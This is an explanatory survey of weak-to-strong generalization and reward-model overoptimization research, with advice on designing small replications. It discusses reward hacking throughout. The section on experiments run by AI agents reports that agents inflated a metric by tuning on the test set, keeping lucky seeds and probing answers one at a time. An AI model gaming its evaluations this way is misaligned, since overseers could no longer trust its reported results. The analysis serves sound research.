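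Theory also supports this. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that equally accurate supervisors can help or harm the same student, because the student can reproduce some kinds of supervisor error but can't represent others. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because the large errors in the first are of a kind it can't represent. The result is for squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, so it doesn't give a number for Llama. It is still a reason not to treat two supervisors as interchangeable just because they have the same accuracy.

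EleutherAI's finding still holds, since Llama improved on Qwen's labels 21 times out of 21. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Llama being larger. One control would be to train a student that is the same size as the supervisor but from another family. If that student gained about as much as the 8-billion-weight Llama, size would not be the explanation.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

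Later work includes supervisor-student pairs from a single model family. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports text-classification results for two small pairs, averaged over three runs, on data that differed from the supervisor's training data. With Qwen2.5, the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor scored 66.3%, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 67.7% and the ceiling was 70.8%, for a PGR of 0.30. With Llama, the 1-billion-parameter supervisor scored 68.2%, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 68.6% and the ceiling was 72.2%, for a PGR of 0.11.

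These gains are small, but the standard deviations were at most 0.15 points, so they are probably not due to chance in training. Compared with plain training, the confidence loss lowered the PGR to 0.18 for Qwen and almost zero for Llama. A method that combined three supervisors reached 0.86 and 0.75. The small accuracy gaps are again a difficulty. Both were only about four points, although the students were 8 and 14 times the size of their supervisors.

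#### Reasoning

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, supervisors supplied answers. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) instead trained students to imitate whole solutions to maths problems, written by smaller supervisors that had already been trained on such problems with reinforcement learning. Its measure was the same as PGR, except that the ceiling was the student's performance after its own reinforcement learning.

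One supervisor with 1.5 billion weights scored 59.0% on a standard maths test. The student, with 7 billion weights, scored 60.2% before training, 71.2% after imitating all of the supervisor's solutions, and 80.2% after reinforcement learning. Imitating all the solutions therefore recovered 12.2 of the 21.2 points between the supervisor and the student trained with reinforcement learning, a share of 0.58. When the student imitated only the solutions that ended in a correct answer, it scored 79.0% and recovered 0.94 of the gap. But selecting those solutions requires an answer key, which the weak-to-strong setup assumes is missing, so 0.58 is the fair comparison.

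With a weaker supervisor, the recovered share did not reflect a decline in the student's score, as in OpenAI's chess experiment. This supervisor, with 0.5 billion weights, scored 32.2%. The same student scored 60.2% before any training and 52.0% after imitating all the supervisor's solutions, a drop of eight points, yet the recovered share was 0.41.

The most dramatic figures in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* come from GPQA, a test of hard multiple-choice science questions. The 1.5-billion-weight supervisor scored 25.8% and the ceiling was 28.3%. The student trained on all of the supervisor's solutions recovered 240% of that gap, and the student trained only on correct solutions recovered 300%. The supervisor and ceiling scores are consistent with a test of 198 questions, on which the gap is only five questions. Applying the error formula to the 240% figure gives a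 standard error of roughly 370 percentage points, and the formula is unreliable when the gap could easily be zero.

That one number also distorts the average recovered share, which comes to 108% over the five tests, as if the student had passed its ceiling. Averaging the scores first and then calculating the share gives 80%.

Small tests are a common problem in this area. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each on three maths benchmarks, without retraining them. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 5 to 15 points. It was largest on two competition tests with 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer adds about three points. The reasoning study included the 40-question test among its five and drew one answer per question. A learner who wants to try weak-to-strong reasoning should use a test with at least several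 hundred questions and draw several answers to each.

#### Experiments run by AI agents

Wen and colleagues chose a pair of models for small experiments, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The performance gap between them was substantial, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each training run took under two hours. The tasks were to judge which of two chatbot responses people preferred, whether a maths solution was correct, and whether code was correct. Most existing methods recovered only about 0.2 of the gap. On the preference task, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap, about twice what OpenAI's students usually recovered on its private preference data.

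The nine AI agents then reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they were in effect tuning on the test set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one test answer at a time and checking whether the PGR rose or fell.

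Some of the agents' ideas did not rely on such tricks. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on the maths and coding tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the method. The best one worked on both tasks, and the other worked only on maths. They also tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, but it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. The 0.97 is good evidence that someone with unlimited feedback can close the gap for one pair of models on one task. For a small replication on preference data, 0.2 is a more realistic expectation.

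### A design for one person

The base versions of Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen2.5 7B, both trained with LoRA, are a reasonable pair. They come from one family, which removes most of the confound in EleutherAI's pair, and their 14-fold difference in size is close to EleutherAI's. The 2025 result for this pair had a gap of only about four points, so the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of models.

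Eight yes/no tasks with at least 1,000 test questions each would be enough. For each one, the supervisor should be clearly better than guessing, and the ceiling should beat it by at least ten points. The experimenter should check this on separate questions before looking at the test set. Otherwise, some tasks will qualify because the supervisor was unlucky on the test, and the student will seem to improve on the supervisor even if it learned nothing.

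With a gap of ten points, the standard error of PGR on a single task is about 0.2, which is too large to support a conclusion. Over eight tasks it falls to about 0.07, or to about 0.05 if the models' right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.5. The best summary is the total gain divided by the total gap, because one task with a tiny gap can't dominate it. The gain in points should appear next to it.

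Training also adds noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one LoRA-trained model varied by 7.7 points over three seeds. It estimates that detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per method, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. That model had 35 billion weights and an unusual architecture, so the numbers may not apply to other models, but a difference between two single runs is still weak evidence.

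Three seeds on each of eight tasks would give 24 comparisons. Each comparison needs a supervisor, a student, a ceiling and a same-size control, which is a copy of the small model trained on the supervisor's labels. That makes 96 runs, half of them on the small model. If this is too many, cutting seeds is better than cutting tasks, because averaging over eight tasks still removes much of the training noise even with one seed each, while extra seeds on one task give no information about any other. The 7-billion-weight model also needs a test before fine-tuning, to catch cases where training made it worse.

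The experimenter should write down the settings and the stopping rule in advance, and use weak labels to choose the stopping point, as EleutherAI did. Positive gains on at least seven of the eight tasks would support the claim, since the probability of this happening by chance is only about 3.5%. OpenAI's students recovered more than 20% of the gap on language tasks even with very weak supervisors, and 20% of a ten-point gap is two points. An average gain near zero, with a 95% interval that stays below two points, would therefore count against the claim for models of this size.

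Before accepting that negative result, the experimenter should check how often the student agrees with its supervisor on the test questions. If they agree almost always, the student has learned to imitate its supervisor, errors included, and the result is real. If they often disagree and the student is no more accurate, it may have trained badly, and the learning rate is the first thing to check. A positive gain could also count against the claim if the same-size control gained just as much, because the student would then have improved on its supervisor for some reason other than being the stronger model.

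## The original reward-model overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold reward model to measure quality because paying people to judge enough responses for a whole curve would be expensive. Later reproductions on open models use the same design.

### From gold labels to a curve

The main experiment has five steps.

1. The team took a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion weights and fine-tuned it on responses that people had written to a wide range of instructions. Papers in this area call the model that writes the responses the policy.
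2. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt. The gold model, a 6-billion-weight reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, scored both, and the team labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, and the team set aside 10,000 of them for validation.
3. The team trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the other 90,000 comparisons. The labels recorded which response won each pair but not the gold scores.
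4. The team optimized the policy against each proxy separately, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling.
5. The gold model scored the resulting responses, and the team plotted the average gold score against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

The team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero on every reward model, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means an average improvement of half a standard deviation.

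The gold labels were perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. The team also tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that label noise makes the decline in gold reward more pronounced, so clean labels probably make a proxy look safer than it would be with human data.

The smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only in the average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that the smaller proxies scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30 was a vague remark about stirring liquids, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.15. The best of 1,000 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, but the best of 30,000, about a pothole, scored 0.55. A learner who tests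 ten prompts may therefore see no pattern.

To avoid drawing new responses for every value of n, the team used an estimator from *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web. The experimenter draws N responses to a prompt once, sorts them by proxy score, and considers every possible group of n. Each response's gold score is weighted by the fraction of groups in which that response has the highest proxy score. For the i-th response, counting from the lowest proxy score, this fraction is C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top response is the best in three of them, the next in two, the third in one and the last in none, so the weights are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. The same four responses also give estimates for n = 1, 3 and 4. The estimate is noisiest when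 n is close to N, because nearly all the weight then falls on one response.

### How far best-of-n moves a policy

Best-of-n sampling changes which responses come out, so it has a KL divergence from the original policy. Gao and colleagues used a formula for it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

All logarithms here are natural. The formula can be derived by ranking every response the policy could write by its proxy score. If u is the fraction of responses that score lower than a given response, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary response and has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the selected responses, or log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

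The divergence is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.00 nats for n = 60,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that taking the best of n is roughly like drawing from the top 1/n of responses, which would give a divergence of log n nats. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the divergence. In OpenAI's summarization work and similar settings, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n needs around 60,000 responses per prompt to reach the same divergence.

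The formula is exact only if the policy never writes the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that in general it is an upper bound on the true divergence. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers. The best-of-n policy can at most always give the better answer, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers take up most of the probability, the formula was already loose at about n = 20. For long, open-ended responses, it is accurate unless n is enormous. A small replication can therefore use the formula safely if its prompts call for paragraph-length responses.

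### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R is

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Each combination of method and proxy has its own fitted coefficients, α and β. In the best-of-n law, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how quickly further optimization reduces the gain.

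The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d* = α/(2β)

and the gold score there is α²/(4β). (The caption of one of the paper's graphs gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

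and its height is β times d*.

Suppose a good proxy has α = 1.0 and β = 0.2, and a poor one has α = 0.8 and β = 0.3. These numbers are for illustration and don't come from the paper. With best-of-n sampling, the laws give these gold scores:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score, good proxy | Gold score, poor proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.17 |
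| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.47 |

With the good proxy, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. A learner who stopped at 1,000 would only see the score rise and might conclude that overoptimization doesn't happen. Even at 60,000 samples, the score is only 7% below its peak. With the poor proxy, the gold score peaks at d = 1.33, which takes about 15 samples, and by n = 1,000 it has lost two-thirds of its gain. Someone limited to a few hundred samples per prompt should therefore choose a poor proxy on purpose.

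For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a gold score of 0.90. If β were 0.25, the peak would move to d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in the fitted coefficients can move it a lot.

The best-of-n curve also falls faster after its peak than the reinforcement-learning curve. At twice the d where each curve peaks, which is four times the KL divergence, the best-of-n law has returned to zero while the reinforcement-learning law is still at 61% of its maximum. A PPO run therefore has to go well past the peak before the decline can be distinguished from noise.

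The slope of the reinforcement-learning law becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so points very close to the starting policy are a poor test of the law. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this flaw, but when the team tried it, the law extrapolated much worse. A power law worked about as well as the original but needed a third coefficient.

### Comparing PPO with best-of-n

PPO peaked at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n and declined more slowly as the divergence grew. Each PPO step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had reported a similar difference. When the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, human raters rated their summaries about equally good, but PPO had moved further from the starting model.

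Some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting either reward, so a PPO run at 10 nats hasn't necessarily been optimized as hard as best-of-n at 10 nats. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score. A learner who replaces PPO with best-of-n to save money can still test whether the gold score rises and then falls, but shouldn't expect the peak to be at the same KL divergence.

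### A prediction made before the data

Gao and colleagues experimented with many formulas, and trying enough of them will eventually produce one that fits the existing data. A close fit alone would therefore be modest evidence for the one they chose.

The team settled on the best-of-n formula when their data stopped at n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This was a harder test than fitting existing data, because the formula couldn't have been chosen to suit the new results. The extrapolation was not very long, though, since sixty times as many samples raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

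The reinforcement-learning law had an easier test, because the team chose its formula with the full curves available. They then fitted its coefficients to the low-divergence part of each run and checked them against the rest. Better support comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The same law fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

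### What a smaller study can cut

Larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores. With reinforcement learning, the team could use one value of α for all proxy sizes, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million weights were barely better than guessing, so the team left them out. Above that size, a small proxy suits a small compute budget because its gold score peaks early. The team used a 12-million-weight proxy for its main tests of data and policy size.

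Proxy reward models of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data helped all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Reusing the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Chance-level validation loss is log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684, with no gain in gold score. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

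This threshold can produce a false negative. A proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons may be almost random, and selecting responses at random leaves the gold score flat. The learner should confirm that the proxy beats chance on held-out pairs before optimizing against it. The exact figure of 2,000 may not carry over to newer models. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies didn't cross the threshold with noticeably less data, and noted that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI. They also found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later addressed.

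Validation loss may also help in choosing a proxy. The team suspected that two proxies with equal loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. The pattern seems not to hold across different kinds of proxy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

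**The policy** is the safest thing to shrink. When the team replaced the 1.2-billion-weight policy with one of 6 billion, the larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found something similar with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, trained against a weak grader that checked answers for specific criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that a stronger panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three during training.

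Shrinking the gold model is risky. Gao and colleagues add in the 2023 conference version that a synthetic setup can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Someone who uses a 1-billion-weight gold model with a 500-million-weight proxy could therefore see little decline in the gold score. Even a very large gold model leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

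Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, to keep it from moving too far. Gao and colleagues varied this penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy reached. A run with a strong penalty settled at a lower divergence, but its gold score there was the same as an unpenalized run's at that divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score for a given divergence, but this only widened the gap between proxy and gold, so the team set the penalty to zero in all its other PPO experiments.

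If this holds, one unpenalized run with regularly saved checkpoints gives the whole curve, which saves a lot of computing because no separate run is needed at each penalty. But this is the least secure result in the paper. Gao, posting online as leogao, said that some other hyperparameters had not led to the same behaviour, although it had appeared in other environments. Lambert takes the opposite view in a textbook, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but may need more training steps to reach that distance. A learner who relies on early stopping should run at least one penalized comparison.

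The same caution applies to the PPO results in general, because the team mostly used default hyperparameters and warned that other settings might show different trends. If a PPO curve on open models peaks somewhere else, the learning rate or batch size could be the cause, so the difference wouldn't refute the law. Best-of-n has no training settings to tune once the proxy exists, which makes its results easier to compare.

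### Why ordinary noise cannot explain the fall

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The mildest version is regressional Goodhart. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise. Responses with very high proxy scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have positive noise, so their gold scores tend to be lower than their proxy scores.

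If the gold score and the noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected gold score of a response is its proxy score multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the gold score has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the gold score accounts for 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the proxy's variance. Each extra point of proxy score then raises the gold score by 0.8 points on average. With a noise standard deviation of 2, the increase is only 0.2 points. More noise makes the increase smaller, but it always stays positive, so more optimization should always help on average. The gold scores in the experiment fell, so the proxy's errors can't all have been noise of this kind.

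Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They interpreted regressional Goodhart as the reason α is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and extremal Goodhart as the reason for most of β. No experiment in the paper separated the two effects. When a reader questioned this division, Gao defended the regressional part and agreed that the rest was unclear.

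This reading does lead to a testable prediction. Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons partway through should reduce the extremal errors, because the proxy would again be within the range of its training data. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances from separate rounds add up, dividing a PPO run into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. In the earlier example, with β = 0.2 and d = 4.48, four rounds would add 1.24 to a score of 0.90. That gain seems implausibly large, and the team expected the law to break down when rounds become too short, but they left the experiment to others.

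The argument against noise depends on how the noise is distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that independent errors can wipe out the gain if they are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to responses with huge errors and ordinary quality. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, stronger optimization eventually gives arbitrarily high quality. They also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, which makes heavy-tailed error a less likely explanation for the fall.

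*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if the proxy's errors are independent of quality, selecting for a high proxy score never does worse on average than choosing at random. Independent, heavy-tailed errors could therefore make the gold score rise and then fall back towards zero. If best-of-n sampling takes the average gold score clearly below zero, the errors must depend on quality, and the proxy is favouring responses that are worse than the policy's usual ones.

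## Overoptimization reproduced by reinforcement learning on open models

OpenAI never released the models behind the original overoptimization curves, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it with models and data that anyone can download. Under PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell, as it had in the original. Later PPO runs on larger open models mostly showed the same pattern, but in some the gold reward never fell.

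### The experiment on Pythia and Alpaca

The policy was Pythia 1.4B. The team made the proxies from Pythia models of three sizes by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. The resulting proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion weights. The gold model was a 7-billion-weight reward model from AlpacaFarm, a published toolkit for simulating human feedback. It was about as large as OpenAI's gold model and more than five times as large as the biggest proxy.

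The prompts came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. AlpacaFarm assigns 10,000 of them to supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 to preference labels, 20,000 to algorithms such as PPO and 2,000 to validation, and leaves 10,000 spare. The team fine-tuned the policy and the proxies on the supervised fine-tuning group. It then built the proxies' training data as OpenAI had, with one comparison for each of 46,000 prompts. The proxies trained on this data for five passes, and their validation accuracy was between 60% and 75%.

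The 46,000 prompts make up most of the dataset, so at least 14,000 of the 20,000 PPO prompts must also have been in the proxies' training data. This overlap probably made the proxies somewhat more reliable during PPO than they would have been on new prompts.

PPO ran for 3,000 steps, except with the largest proxy, where it ran for 6,000 because the policy changed more slowly. The main comparison averaged three PPO seeds. Most other PPO results used one PPO seed, but the team trained five proxies from different seeds and averaged the results of optimizing against each.

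The reproduction was qualitative, meaning that the team compared the shapes of the curves and didn't fit the original formulas. The gold reward fell further as PPO continued, and the effects of proxy size and training data followed the original trends. Two things were different:

- With clean labels, the team found the fall difficult to observe under best-of-n sampling, although it drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt.
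- Validation loss didn't predict which proxies would fail. Among five 44-million-weight proxies that differed only in their seeds, the one with the highest loss showed no overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss are equally robust.

The second difference matters for a small replication because someone who trains a single proxy could happen to get one that resists overoptimization, and its validation loss would not reveal this. Training several proxies takes little compute at this size. Coste and colleagues released their code with the 2024 conference version of the paper.

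### Why the team flipped a quarter of the labels

In many of their experiments, the team reversed 25% of the gold model's choices before training the proxies. They did this for realism, since human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, and because the noise made overoptimization visible within their computing budget.

Suppose the gold model prefers response A to response B. Similar pairs always favour A when the labels are clean, but only three times out of four when 25% of the labels are flipped, so A's average lead falls from 100 percentage points to 50. When a signal halves, a learner needs roughly four times as many examples to detect it equally well, so 46,000 noisy comparisons are very roughly as informative as 11,500 clean ones. The noise therefore makes the proxy worse, and the gold reward of a policy trained on a worse proxy peaks earlier.

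This is a reasonable way to save money, but it changes what the experiment shows. People disagree mostly about close calls, but random flips affect obvious cases just as often. A learner who sees a fall only with flipped labels has shown that a badly trained proxy fails, which is a weaker result than OpenAI's. Also running one condition with clean labels would show how much of the fall depends on the noise.

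The validation labels should stay clean. If 25% of them are wrong too, a perfect proxy scores only 75%, and one that agrees with the gold model on 75% of pairs scores 62.5%.

### Ensembles of proxies

The main purpose of the study was to test a remedy. The team trained five proxies on the same data with different seeds and combined their scores R₁ to R₅ in three ways:

- mean: the average of the five scores
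- worst case: min(R₁, …, R₅)
- uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ · variance, where the variance measures how much the five disagree and λ sets the size of the penalty

Suppose five proxies give a strange response scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 4.0, and all give an ordinary response 1.3. The strange response has the higher mean, 1.64, because one proxy overrates it. Its worst-case score is 0.9. Its uncertainty-weighted score, the mean minus λ times the variance of 1.40, is 0.94 with λ = 0.5. The ordinary response scores 1.3 under both of these methods, so both rank it higher.

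Under best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, but the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods showed none.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold reward.

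The team also compared the final policies prompt by prompt, using gold scores. Under PPO, the uncertainty-weighted policy beat the single-proxy policies on 60% of prompts with clean labels and 63% with noisy ones. The policy trained on the average of five 7-million-weight proxies won on only 51%, which is no real improvement.

Disagreement among the proxies helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, so the policy was finding responses that some proxies scored much higher than others did. The variance grew by only about 20% when PPO optimized the uncertainty-weighted score.

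An ensemble can't help when all its members make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in its reward model, but don't eliminate it. Some kinds of hacking survived because every reward model in the ensemble had similar error patterns. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalized better than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed. Their gold model was also a trained reward model, so it could have missed any flaw it shared with the proxies. Their claim to have practically eliminated overoptimization is therefore best read as applying to that gold model and the prompts they used.

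Running PPO with several reward models takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used one shared network with three output layers and took the lowest of the three scores, which worked about as well as three separate models. They also reproduced the basic finding a second time. With a 1.3-billion-weight policy and proxy from the OPT family and a 6.7-billion-weight gold model, the gold reward, averaged over three seeds, again rose and then fell under ordinary PPO. Both reproductions used Alpaca prompts, so they test the finding on different models but the same data.

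Ahmed and colleagues used three ensemble members, citing earlier work in which a fourth and fifth brought no gain. But Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gap between three and four members, and little difference between four and five. A related survey in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

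### What breaks in a small PPO run

A falling gold reward could also come from faulty training. The most common problems each have a fairly cheap check.

#### An untrained value model

PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. PPO makes tokens more probable if the outcome was better than predicted. A new value model predicts badly, so the first updates can push the policy in nearly random directions. To address this, *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained only the value model for the first 30 steps.

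A learner can check the value model by computing

1 − Var(reward − prediction) / Var(reward)

on each batch. A value of 0 means that the model does no better than predicting the same reward every time. If it is still near 0 when the KL divergence starts to climb quickly, the value model needs a longer head start.

Wang and colleagues also standardized each reward using the mean and variance of the previous 1,000 rewards. Anyone who copies this should plot the raw proxy scores, because standardized scores stay near zero on average even when the proxy reward is rising.

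#### Length drift

If a proxy has learned to score long answers higher, the policy will learn to write them. When asked for the airport nearest Seattle, one of Coste and colleagues' single-proxy policies named the right one and then repeated, with small variations, that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. This is real overoptimization, but it can also distort the measurement. Responses in that experiment were limited to 256 tokens, and a gold model may score an answer lower just because the limit cut it off.

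The learner should record the average length and the share of responses that reach the limit. If that share rises as the gold reward falls, the learner should either raise the limit or score only the responses that finished. A comparison that adjusts for length is also useful. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best PPO policy raised the win rate against a reference model from 4.6% to 12.6% without the adjustment and from 3.1% to 11.1% with it. The gain was 8 percentage points either way, so length explained little of it.

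#### Misleading KL estimates

In a small batch of sampled responses, the average of log(new probability / old probability) is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. Coste and colleagues instead averaged half the square of the log ratio, which is never negative but is accurate only while the policy is close to its starting point. If a model goes from answering yes 1% of the time to always answering yes, the true divergence is 4.6 nats, but this estimate gives 10.6.

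Most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 on this scale. If the log ratios were for whole responses, 150 would correspond to a typical log ratio of about 17, and so to a true divergence of very roughly 17 nats. The positions of their PPO peaks therefore aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

A simple alternative is to average the plain log ratio over several hundred responses and report its standard error. The average should be zero before training, since the two models are identical. If it later becomes clearly negative, the sampling settings may be wrong. Many programs sample only from the most probable tokens, so the responses don't come from the distribution used to compute the log ratio. Coste and colleagues turned this restriction off during PPO.

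#### Collapse

An update that is too large can damage the policy so badly that it writes broken or repetitive text. The gold reward then falls, which looks like overoptimization on a graph that shows only the gold reward. Repetitive text isn't enough to distinguish the two, since the Seattle answer was repetitive too. The proxy reward is more informative because it keeps rising during overoptimization but usually falls when the policy has broken down.

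If the proxy reward leaves the cause of a fall unclear, the learner can repeat the run with a learning rate a few times smaller and plot both runs against KL divergence. A fall caused by overoptimization should reappear at a roughly similar divergence, whereas one caused by updates that were too large should shrink or disappear. The run with the smaller learning rate needs more steps to reach the same divergence, so stopping both runs after the same number of steps would be misleading.

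### PPO curves from 2025

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Both papers compare an ordinary reward model with a new design and report several cases in which the gold reward didn't fall.

| Study | Policy | Proxy | Gold reward under PPO |
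|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | ordinary, trained on the same dataset as the PPO prompts | rose slowly, then fell |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | ordinary, 7B, trained on a different dataset | no clear sign of reward hacking |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | new design, trained on the same dataset as the PPO prompts | rose throughout |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary designs, 8B | fell from early in training |
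| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | new design, 8B | rose throughout |

The second row is surprising, because a proxy should be less reliable on prompts unlike its training data. The size of that proxy's training set may explain the result, since it had 80,000 comparisons and the proxy trained on the same dataset as the PPO prompts had 20,000. The second-row proxy also started from the same 7-billion-weight Mistral model as the gold model, so the two may have made the same errors. PPO's single pass over the prompts may also have been too short, since Coste and colleagues had to double their steps for a larger proxy. A longer run with an unrelated gold model would help separate these explanations.

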